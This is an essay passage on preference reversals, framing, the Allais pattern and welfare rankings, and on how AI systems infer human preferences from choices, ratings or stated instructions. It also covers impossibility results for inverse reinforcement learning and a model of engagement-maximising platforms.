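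These are good reasons not to treat donations as a measure of pleasure. A student who gave $2 in Crumpler and Grossman's experiment did not necessarily get $2 worth of enjoyment, and a household that gave $5 on its doorstep may have been worse off than if nobody had called. But these reasons do not show that the pleasure is worth nothing when it occurs. If we count Maya's enjoyment of a good meal, it would be odd to ignore her enjoyment of having paid for someone else's. Her agent can tell her truthfully what her gifts achieved and count her pleasure at the news as a benefit to her, without choosing charities by how good their letters make her feel.

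## What do inconsistent choices show?

Ana's lunchtime and midnight choices conflict, but they are about twelve hours apart, and by midnight the clips are in front of her. In experiments, people make contradictory choices between the same two options within an hour or two, without learning anything new about either. A system that treats choices as preferences would then have to satisfy two contradictory preferences.

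### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had students choose between two bets and later put a price on each one separately. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a lower chance of a much larger prize. On average the two paid about the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who gave these prices, in points that he could exchange for money:

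| Bet | If he wins | If he loses | Average result | Lowest price he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35/36 chance of gaining 400 | 1/36 chance of losing 100 | 386 | 400 |
| Riskier | 11/36 chance of gaining 1,600 | 25/36 chance of losing 150 | 385 | 550 |

He chose between these bets three times and took the safer one every time. He also priced them three times and always gave the riskier one a higher price.

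Suppose a utility function u represents his preferences. His lowest selling price for a bet should be a sum that he finds exactly as good as the bet, so

u(riskier bet) = u(550 points) and u(safer bet) = u(400 points).

Since he would rather have more points than fewer, u(riskier bet) must be greater than u(safer bet). But he chose the safer bet, which requires the opposite. No utility function can meet both conditions, however much he dislikes risk.

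Someone could exploit this with what economists call a money pump. They sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one, and then buy that from him for 400. He now has no bet and 150 fewer points, and by his answers he should be willing to make the same trades again.

The first experiment asked 173 students about imaginary bets. 73% of them priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one, while 83% never made the opposite reversal. Carelessness could produce this pattern only if the students had chosen almost at random, but they rated their preferences as strong on average, including the ones they reversed. In the last experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. Eleven still reversed their preference at least once.

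Economists suspected that the psychologists' method was flawed. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed possible explanations for the reversals, including that students expect psychologists to deceive them, and tried to rule each one out. Reversals were at least as common among people playing for real money as among those who were not.

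The effect also appears outside gambling. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people chose a smaller, sooner sum over a larger, later one 74% of the time, but bid more for the smaller sum only 31% of the time.

### Framing and the Allais pattern

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 22% chose the certain option. Psychologists call this a framing effect, because the wording changes people's choices even though the outcomes are the same. A 2014 replication with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples found the effect again, at about half its original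 size.

The economist Maurice Allais described a different kind of inconsistency in 1953. In this version, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is much bigger. But someone who maximises expected utility will choose A over B only if

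0.11 u(£1m) > 0.10 u(£5m) + 0.01 u(£0),

and D over C only if the inequality runs the other way. Tickets 12–100 drop out of both comparisons, because they pay the same whichever gamble in the pair you take.

The Allais pattern is less damaging than the reversals with prices, because we can rank all four gambles with A above B and D above C. A person who chooses this way may therefore have consistent preferences over gambles, but they cannot be ranking the gambles by their average utility. An assistant that assumed they were would predict some of their choices wrongly.

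The Allais pattern also depends more on the details of the experiment. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put classic gambling questions, including a version of Allais's, to about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found most of the original patterns, though often in a weaker form. But in a 2022 review, Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues called the Allais pattern fragile. It was most likely to appear when the prizes were large and imaginary, and some experimental designs reversed it.

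### Error, context or construction?

The student who priced the riskier bet at 550 points may have had a stable preference that he sometimes reported wrongly. He may instead have had one preference when choosing and another when pricing. Or he may have had no preference between the bets until someone asked him, and then formed one from whatever the question brought to mind.

Errors can make people's choices conflict with the prices they put on bets, even when their preferences stay the same. Suppose everyone prefers the riskier of two bets, and their prices reflect this 90% of the time but their choices only 60% of the time. Then 40% of people will choose the safer bet, but only 10% will price it higher.

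O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, allow for errors in people's responses when they reanalyse 323 experiments from earlier studies and 424 newer ones. People chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied in 72% of the older experiments and 80% of the newer ones. But if errors are equally likely in either direction, and people's preferences are spread evenly around the average, we would not expect most people to choose the safer option when most value it less than the riskier one. The results clearly contradicted this prediction in only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones.

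This is weaker support for stable preferences than it seems, because the test misses many inconsistencies. In the newer experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues also compared each person's choices with their valuations. Assuming that preferences and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of the groups. They tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome bet, and less cautious when the bet had three outcomes. The bell-curve assumption could have distorted these results, since the valuations were noticeably lopsided. But if the results are right, the usual summary that people are more cautious when choosing than when pricing is too simple.

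Other results are harder to explain by errors alone. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found that clear majorities chose low-risk options even though people valued high-risk ones more on average. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, people chose the safer bet both times in 66% of pairs but bid more for the riskier bet in 61%. Their attention to probabilities and prizes also changed between choosing and bidding, which suggests they weighed the bets differently in each task.

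One of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed thought his price for the riskier bet had changed because he wasn't comparing it with anything. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports evidence against this explanation. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both random error and the way people have to respond.

Slovic came to believe that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, people who price an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually by too little when the chance of winning is small. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two prizes affected which bet people priced higher but not which they chose. The difference between the possible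 losses affected their choices but not their prices.

*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, by Composto, Duncan and colleagues, reviews a more general theory of how people construct preferences. According to query theory, people recall reasons for and against each option, and the reasons they look for first make the others harder to recall. A frame can therefore change a person's preference by changing which reasons they look for first.

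How an assistant should handle inconsistent choices depends on what causes them. If Ben has a stable preference between two flights but reports it with random errors, the assistant can ask more than once and average his answers. If his preference depends on context, the assistant has to know which context counts. If he constructs the preference when asked, the wording of the question partly determines his answer, and repeating the question will make the assistant more confident in an answer that its own wording helped produce.

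Judgements can be inconsistent, just as choices can. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) studies cases in which people judge one treatment more ethical by one method and a different treatment more ethical by another. A defender of the valuation account needs a way to decide which of a person's conflicting judgements is the considered one.

### Bernheim and Rangel's cautious ranking

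In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to keep choice as the standard without making claims about what lies behind it. They separate the options from the frame, which is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. They distinguish the two by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. For example, a red car is still red if Ben's assistant picks it, so its color is part of the option, but being the first car Ben sees in a list is part of the frame because it concerns how he chooses.

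They then count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Let C(X, d) be the options that a person is willing to choose from the set X in frame d. Then

x P\* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every admissible frame d and every set X that contains both x and y.

Suppose Ben needs phone insurance. The Budget plan costs £5 a month with an excess of £150, meaning he pays the first £150 of any claim. The Full plan costs £12 a month with no excess. The Poor plan also costs £12 a month but has an excess of £150. Ben's choices depend on how a comparison site sorts the plans.

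| Plans on offer | Sorted by monthly price | Sorted by excess |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and Full | Budget | Full |
| Budget and Poor | Budget | Budget |
| Full and Poor | Full | Full |
| All three | Budget | Full |

Ben never picks the Poor plan when another is available, so Budget P\* Poor and Full P\* Poor. But his choice between Budget and Full varies, so P\* does not rank them. An assistant that follows P\* should never buy him the Poor plan, and it has no basis for choosing between the other two.

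Bernheim and Rangel prove that the incomplete ranking P\* has no cycles, so nobody can build a money pump from it. It also never implies that Ben could improve on a plan he picked in an admissible frame, and no other criterion with this property makes more comparisons. When a person's choices are fully consistent, P\* gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

But each new frame can only remove comparisons from the ranking. Suppose an insurer designs a page that labels the Poor plan "Recommended", and Ben picks that plan when the page offers him all three. If the page counts as an admissible frame, P\* no longer ranks the Poor plan below either of the others. The assistant's conclusions therefore depend on which frames its developer admits.

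### Which frames should count?

Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding a frame if the person misperceived the options in it. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Nobody would infer that they are indifferent to being hit by a car. Similarly, if Ben cannot remember the excess after using the page sorted by price, the assistant has a reason to ignore what he chose there. It would then rank Full above Budget, based on his choice on the other page.

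The reason comes from a memory test, though, not from Ben's choices. Suppose he read and remembered every number on both pages. Then he made no mistake about the options on either page, and we cannot tell from his choices alone whether he should give more weight to the monthly price or the excess. Anyone who discards his choice on one page has to judge that his choice on the other is a better guide to what he prefers or to what is good for him.

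The assistant can't resolve the inconsistency by asking Ben which page he would rather use because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, his answer is only another choice, made in a frame of its own. Letting that choice overrule the earlier ones would mean giving it a higher status, and if we justified that status by a further choice, the further choice would need the same justification, and so on without end. Counting how often he picks each plan doesn't help either, because a website can create any number of pages that favour one plan.

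The same argument applies to the limit Ana sets on her phone at lunch. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people trust choices made at a distance from temptation, while others think we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us. We cannot settle that disagreement by looking at people's choices.

### The inner rational agent

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a common way of handling inconsistent choices, which they call preference purification. They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. On this view, the agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on context, and the economist tries to recover them by removing the errors. Infante and colleagues deny that psychology gives us any reason to believe in this inner agent.

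"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed first. Even with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, he might still want the cake more when he sees it first. Better reasoning would help him act on his desires, but reasoning doesn't require those desires to stay the same when the display changes. If they change, there is no context-free preference between cake and fruit to recover.

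This seems right about the cake, and if so, removing errors will not always leave a complete ranking. That is less of a problem for P\*, which can leave cake and fruit unranked, and a considered valuation can also have gaps.

Sugden proposes valuing opportunity instead of satisfying preferences. In the simplest version, adding to a person's options never makes their position worse, whatever they would choose before or after. People can benefit without consistent preferences, because what matters is that they can get what they want when they want it. The cafeteria customer should be free to take cake today and fruit tomorrow, and nobody has to decide which he really prefers.

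The proposal avoids much guesswork about people's minds, but it has drawbacks. It can't rank offering Ben only Budget against offering him only Full, since neither set contains the other. It counts adding the Poor plan as no loss, even if the insurer's label leads him to buy it. And a lock on Ana's phone reduces her opportunities at midnight, although she asked for it, as many people in the phone experiment did.

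Sugden's criterion is also less useful for a system that acts on people's behalf than for one that shows them their options. If Ben asks his assistant to renew his insurance while he is away, the assistant has to pick a plan, and a rule about leaving him free to choose does not determine which one.

### Inconsistencies that people disown

People regard some of their own inconsistencies as mistakes. An assistant can help with these without assuming they have a complete set of hidden preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after the experimenter explained the money pump, but two refused to change anything.

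One student had defended his price for a risky bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was much lower than a half, he admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds, so he had overlooked something by his own standards. Another student accepted that his answers came from "two different models" but thought both were good enough for betting, and said "I wouldn't change them".

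Eleven people is a very small sample. The experimenter also became more directive when they resisted, so some may have given in to please her colleagues or to end the interview. Later experiments put less pressure on people, with mixed results. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the rule that the Allais pattern breaks, and most of those who had broken it kept breaking it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which principles they wanted their decisions to follow and then had them choose between gambles. When choices conflicted with principles, many participants revised their choices to fit.

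The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory the Allais pattern violates, had a similar experience. He made the usual pair of choices when Allais put the problem to him, then laid out the gambles by ticket, as in the table above, and decided that one of his choices had been a mistake. Framing effects can be harder to correct. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who reread both versions of the disease problem often still wanted to avoid risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to take risks when they were described as lives lost, but also wanted their answers to agree.

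Someone who willingly revises an answer may not have had the revised preference all along. If the student with the 550-point price lowers it to 380, he may be correcting an error or forming a preference for the first time. An assistant can often act on the new answer without knowing which, provided that it did not push him towards that answer. For example, an assistant could show Ben the price and excess of each plan together, point out that he chose Budget on one page and Full on the other, and ask whether he wants to settle on one. If he sees this comparison and is happy to keep both answers, the assistant should treat his preference as unsettled.

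## Can a system learn valuations from what people do or say?

Ben's assistant could show him his two conflicting choices and ask whether he wanted to settle on one. A system that learns from thousands of clicks or ratings can't discuss each one with the person, so it needs a rule that connects what people do with what they prefer. If the system's target is what people judge better, the rule has to allow for choices that go against their judgement.

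### The noisy-choice model

The most common rule in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, or the noisy-choice model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (It is not the β in the formula for present bias.) If β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, x and y, only the gap between their utilities matters:

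P(x) / P(y) = exp(β × (U(x) − U(y)))

A system uses the formula in reverse and looks for the utilities that would make the observed choices most likely. Developers train reward models in much the same way, assuming that raters are more likely to mark the response they find more rewarding. The method works well when mistakes are random. If Ben picks the cheaper of two identical train tickets 95 times out of 100, the system can treat the other five choices as mistakes.

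Ana's mistakes are systematic. In the present-bias example, she judges watching to be 1 unit worse than sleeping (3 units of enjoyment against 4 of tiredness). But at midnight she gives the tiredness only 70% of its weight, so she acts as if watching were 0.2 units better. If β is 5, she will watch on about 73% of nights.

Now suppose a system knows that β is 5 but knows nothing about her bias. It sees her watch on 22 nights out of 30 and solves

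exp(5 × gap) = 22/8

The system infers that the person values watching about 0.2 units more than sleep. It has mistaken a temptation for a value, and data from more nights will only make it more confident. Changing β would not help, because the model assumes that anyone who prefers sleep will choose it on at least half of all nights, so it can treat lapses as noise only if they are a minority.

### Modelling the bias as well

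One remedy is to include the bias in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In their model, a person multiplies the value of anything d steps in the future by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23.

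Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice doesn't foresee her own impatience. She takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation when she gets there. Beth does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The noisy-choice model can explain both walks only as mistakes. Alice passed up a closer branch of the doughnut shop, so her route was inefficient even if she wanted doughnuts, and Beth walked further than she needed to.

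In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. A model that leaves out impatience infers that they prefer doughnuts. The model that includes it gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café. In a sample this small, 54% is too close to half to show that most people would agree with the model, but it does show that many people don't assume someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

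The same program can allow for false beliefs. If someone walks towards a noodle shop that has closed, the program accounts for the possibility that they didn't know it had closed. An observer needs to make the same allowance for Tony at the pizzeria.

For Ana, a bias-aware system would have to compare at least two explanations. Tiredness might make her worse off by 4 units, which she gives 70% of their weight at midnight, or by only 2.8 units, which she gives full weight. Either way, she acts at midnight as if watching were better by 0.2 units, so the system can't distinguish the explanations from her midnight choices, however many it observes. A single request at lunch could distinguish them, because she would want the app to close that night only if the first explanation is right.

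Bias-aware inference has two weaknesses. The designers might leave out a bias that nobody has discovered yet, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. They also have to decide what counts as a bias. The system treats Ana's impatience as a distortion of her preferences because its designers built it to. Someone who thinks we appreciate pleasures properly only when they are close could say that Ana undervalues the clips at lunch. Her choices at lunch and at midnight would fit that description equally well.

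### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. Suppose a system already knows what Ana would do in every possible situation, so that it has nothing left to learn by watching her. Call this complete description of her behaviour π. The system wants to split π into a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. All her biases belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

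p(R) = π

Any reward function R, however absurd, fits Ana's behavior when paired with some planner. Let p be the planner that produces her policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so nothing Ana does can count against R.

Someone might answer that this planner is a cheat and that we should look for a more natural one. But each natural planner has a mirror image. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

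−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If Ana's behaviour fits the theory that she values sleep and gives in to temptation, it also fits the theory that she values exhaustion and is systematically bad at getting it. An assistant would act very differently depending on which theory it accepted.

| Theory of Ana | Reward function | What an assistant maximising it would do |
|---|---|---|
| She values sleep but gives in at midnight | R | Help her sleep |
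| She has the opposite values and plans against them | −R | Keep her awake |
| She is fully rational and values doing exactly what she does | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Let her carry on |
| She is fully anti-rational and values doing anything else | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Make her do something else |
| She values nothing and simply behaves this way | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

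The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its loss on some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible on any reward function. Every reward function fits Ana's behaviour, so the system can't rule that one out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Given the simplest pair that fits Ana's behaviour, a slightly longer program can run that planner on that reward function to obtain π, and then output the planner "always do π" with a reward of zero for everything. So the theory that Ana values nothing is at most slightly more complex than the simplest theory that fits. A similar argument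 covers the fully rational and fully anti-rational theories. Turning a sensible theory into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, so those two are always about equally simple. These arguments assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible theory is much more complex than the simplest one, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to specify that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is less convincing, because Ana's behaviour is itself very complicated, and the shortest way to describe it might be to describe the values and habits that produce it.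 But even if the sensible theory were the simplest, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical". If a system initially treats R as 99 times as likely as −R, no amount of data will change that ratio. In physics such a tie would be harmless, because both theories would give the same predictions. It matters for an assistant because the assistant uses the theory to decide what to do for Ana. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* says that here we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

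### Assumptions that restore inference

People work out each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable attempt to get it. They call these normative assumptions and think a system needs some too. The simplest would be that people usually do better by their own values than they would by acting at random. That rules out the theory that Ana wants to be exhausted, but many other theories of what she wants remain possible.

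Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a stronger assumption called resource rationality, on which people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A system built on this assumption can explain many mistakes without a separate entry for each, and it gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. The assumption also provides a reason to reject anti-rational theories, because nobody saves effort by working out the best option and then doing the opposite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the assumption may solve the problem. The assumption also brings the system's target closer to a considered valuation, since they associate preferences with how people would act if more thoughtful and informed.

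*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that when people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, harder cases reveal more about how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose Ben takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the two options are equally good for him, so getting wet must be four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing (0.8/0.2). Cloudless days and downpours would not reveal this, because nearly everyone makes the same decision on those days. The paper proves that an observer can sometimes recover the exact trade-off even when the person decides imperfectly. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, though, the observer must assume something about how people go wrong.

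A system could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and expect to lose because he looks so confident. Her call is consistent with both aims, even though they are opposites. If we could see that she was calculating the odds from the cards, we would have evidence that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards, which is a hard problem.

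The theorem also covers what people say, because speech is part of their behaviour, so asking Ana does not avoid the problem. Her "I really should stop" fits the theory that she judges sleep better and says so, but it also fits the theory that she always says the reverse of what she thinks. To take her remark at face value, a system must assume that people are usually sincere about such things and usually know their own judgements. This assumption is modest, and anyone who accepts the valuation account has good reason to make it.

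### Does asking work better?

Three studies from 2026 compare what people say they want from AI with what they choose or rate highly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) analysed data from 267 adults in the United States, who made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants had a reason to write carefully, because an AI's decision might determine their bonus. Ellis and Huang gave each person's 13 choices to one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, and each copy predicted 13 new choices by the same person.

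The copy with the past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. A copy that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%, so the instructions provided about two thirds of the improvement that the choices did. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, if those choices weren't easy ones.

Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a person's 13 choices, a copy of Claude that followed them predicted 73% correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from 74%. These instructions were about six times as long as the ones people wrote. This shows that a written description can convey as much as the choices do. It doesn't show what people could add from self-knowledge, since Claude had only their choices. The writer also matters, because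 instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than the human ones.

The agent based on choices was more accurate for 46% of participants and the one based on instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than guessing. People whose choices more often showed the Allais pattern or similar effects were harder to predict, especially from their instructions.

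Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both kinds of information and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. When a person's words and choices conflict, the way a company trained its model may therefore determine which the agent follows.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said in a survey how much they cared about seven qualities of chatbot answers, such as being factual, creative or safe, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, the largest effect of any feature in the study. The survey had not asked about length.

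People who said they cared more about a quality tended to prefer models that other participants saw as strong on it. But they did not reliably prefer answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of that quality. This is only weak evidence that people lack self-knowledge, because some of the text measures were crude. The measure of how factual and informative an answer was, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words. People also saw longer answers as more factual, so a rater could reward length while sincerely trying to reward information.

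People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings, but participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this. Asking users "Do you want shorter answers?" on a settings page may therefore be more useful than asking how much they value helpfulness. But Chen and colleagues found that information about individuals barely improved predictions. A model of the average user ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers correctly. The best source of personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while improving the general model added 1.11. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, so there was little personal data to learn from.

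In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 office workers read pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI help them answer. Afterwards they ranked four features of the emails by importance. On average they put urgency first, but it had almost no overall relation to their choices. The best predictor was how much effort the reply would take. A rule that weighted the features by these rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly fewer than one that weighted them equally (58.9%). A rule based on the workers' behaviour predicted 61.3%.

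The study is weaker evidence against self-reports than its title suggests. Participants ranked effort just behind urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, although Lai and colleagues describe a complete inversion of preferences. The behavioural rule also seems to have had an advantage, because its weights came from the same set of choices it then predicted. The study used only 16 emails, all written for an imaginary project manager.

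People can know which option they judge to be better even if they often misjudge what drives their choices. Participants in the email study had to explain a pattern across 15 of their own choices, which required them to identify causes. Ana might blame boredom for watching clips when the real cause is dread of tomorrow, and still be right that she thinks sleep would be better. A valuation is a comparison between options, so an assistant trying to learn Ana's valuation should ask her to compare the options, not to explain her behavior.

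### What later choices cannot test

All three studies measure success by how well a method predicts choices or ratings. That is a sensible test of whether a system can predict people, but it can't show that the system should try to satisfy what it predicts.

Suppose one assistant learns from a month of Ana's viewing and another from a note in which she wrote, "I want to stop at eleven." A researcher tests both on the next 30 nights. The first predicts that she will watch past eleven every night, and the second predicts that she will stop. If she watches past eleven on 22 nights, the first assistant scores 73% and the second 27%. The researcher would conclude that Ana's viewing is better evidence of her preferences than her note. On the valuation account, the second assistant identified her preference correctly, and its score measured only how often she acted on it.

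This matters less for the lottery study, where nothing tempted people to choose against their judgement. Ellis and Huang say that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias separates what they state from what they choose. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues studied, someone who gives an answer 80 out of 100 is judging it, so a conflict between ratings and stated priorities is partly a conflict between particular and general judgements. We can't assume that the particular judgement is the considered one, especially if the answer's length influenced it without the rater noticing.

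A developer who wants to track valuations needs a different test, such as asking people afterwards, when they are calm and know how things turned out, whether they were glad of what the system did. Some researchers have tried a related approach with social media feeds, ranking posts by what users say they want to see. But this test also needs a normative assumption. If Ana says on Sunday that she was glad the app closed on four nights and sorry it closed on one, the developer can use her answers to score the assistant only after deciding that her judgment on Sunday is better than her judgment at midnight.

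## What happens when systems are built to maximise choices?

Most feeds learn from engagement, and chatbots learn partly from ratings. Few companies test their products by asking people later what they were glad of. Feeds and chatbots test the choice account on a large scale, but imperfectly. They count only some choices, and the companies that run them often earn money from those choices, so a bad result might come from the business rather than from the concept of preference. In one theoretical model, the profit motive is removed to see what would still go wrong.

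### A platform that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that wants only to make its users better off, but can observe only how long they stay. They divide the user into two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

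- v is the average value to system 2 of an item, while it still wants to watch.
- W is what system 2 could have got elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

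Suppose Ana opens the app and at first wants to be there. She watches one item, and with probability q she is then in the same position as before. The number of items she can expect to watch in this phase, N, is therefore 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − q). Each item is worth v − W to her, where v is the item's value and W is what she gives up to watch it.

Then system 2 has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. If M is the number of extra items she can expect to watch, then M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Each of these costs her W. Adding the two phases together gives

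expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, foreseeing both phases. If the second formula gives a negative number, Ana doesn't open it, so her session length and utility are both zero.

If W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, Ana wants five items on average and gains 5 units from them. The table shows what happens when the platform changes what it serves.

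| Version of the feed | p | q | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |

The platform can't distinguish the second version from the fourth. If it tried each on a random group of users like Ana, both would add three items to the average visit. But one leaves her 3 units worse off and the other leaves her 3 units better off. Although the platform has the right target, it can't tell from its evidence whether it is getting closer.

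In the third version, Ana would watch nearly 11 items and end up about 0.7 units worse off than if she had never opened the app, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of zero. In Ana's case, that value is 5/6, and she watches ten items. If a platform kept raising p, engagement would climb steadily until its users suddenly left.

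Clips that are harder to stop watching may also be better clips. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p. Ana's utility then peaks at 6.5 units, when p is about 0.55 and she watches about six items. Her visits keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, when she watches 14 or 15 items and gains nothing. Longer visits therefore indicate higher utility only up to about six items, and the average session length doesn't show where that point is.

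### Long sessions without temptation

Engagement can be misleading even when p is zero. Suppose Ben wants to know how to pair his headphones with his phone. One good video would answer his question and be worth 5 units to him. Watching any video takes time he values at 1 unit, so he gains 4 and leaves. If he instead gets poor videos worth 1.5 units each, and needs four of them on average, he gains only 2. A platform that maximised session length would show him the poor videos.

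Ben never acts against his judgement here. He would choose the good video if he could tell which one it was, so the example is evidence against session length as a measure, but not against the choice account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content serves users strictly worse than the best available content, the most engaging content must have either a higher p or both a higher q and a lower v. Only a higher p involves a conflict between what people choose and what they judge better.

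The model also cannot show that the valuation account is right about that conflict, because it assumes that system 2's preferences are the real ones. On the choice account, Ana's decision to delete the app is just one more choice, and it conflicts with her choices of clips just as her lunchtime limit did.

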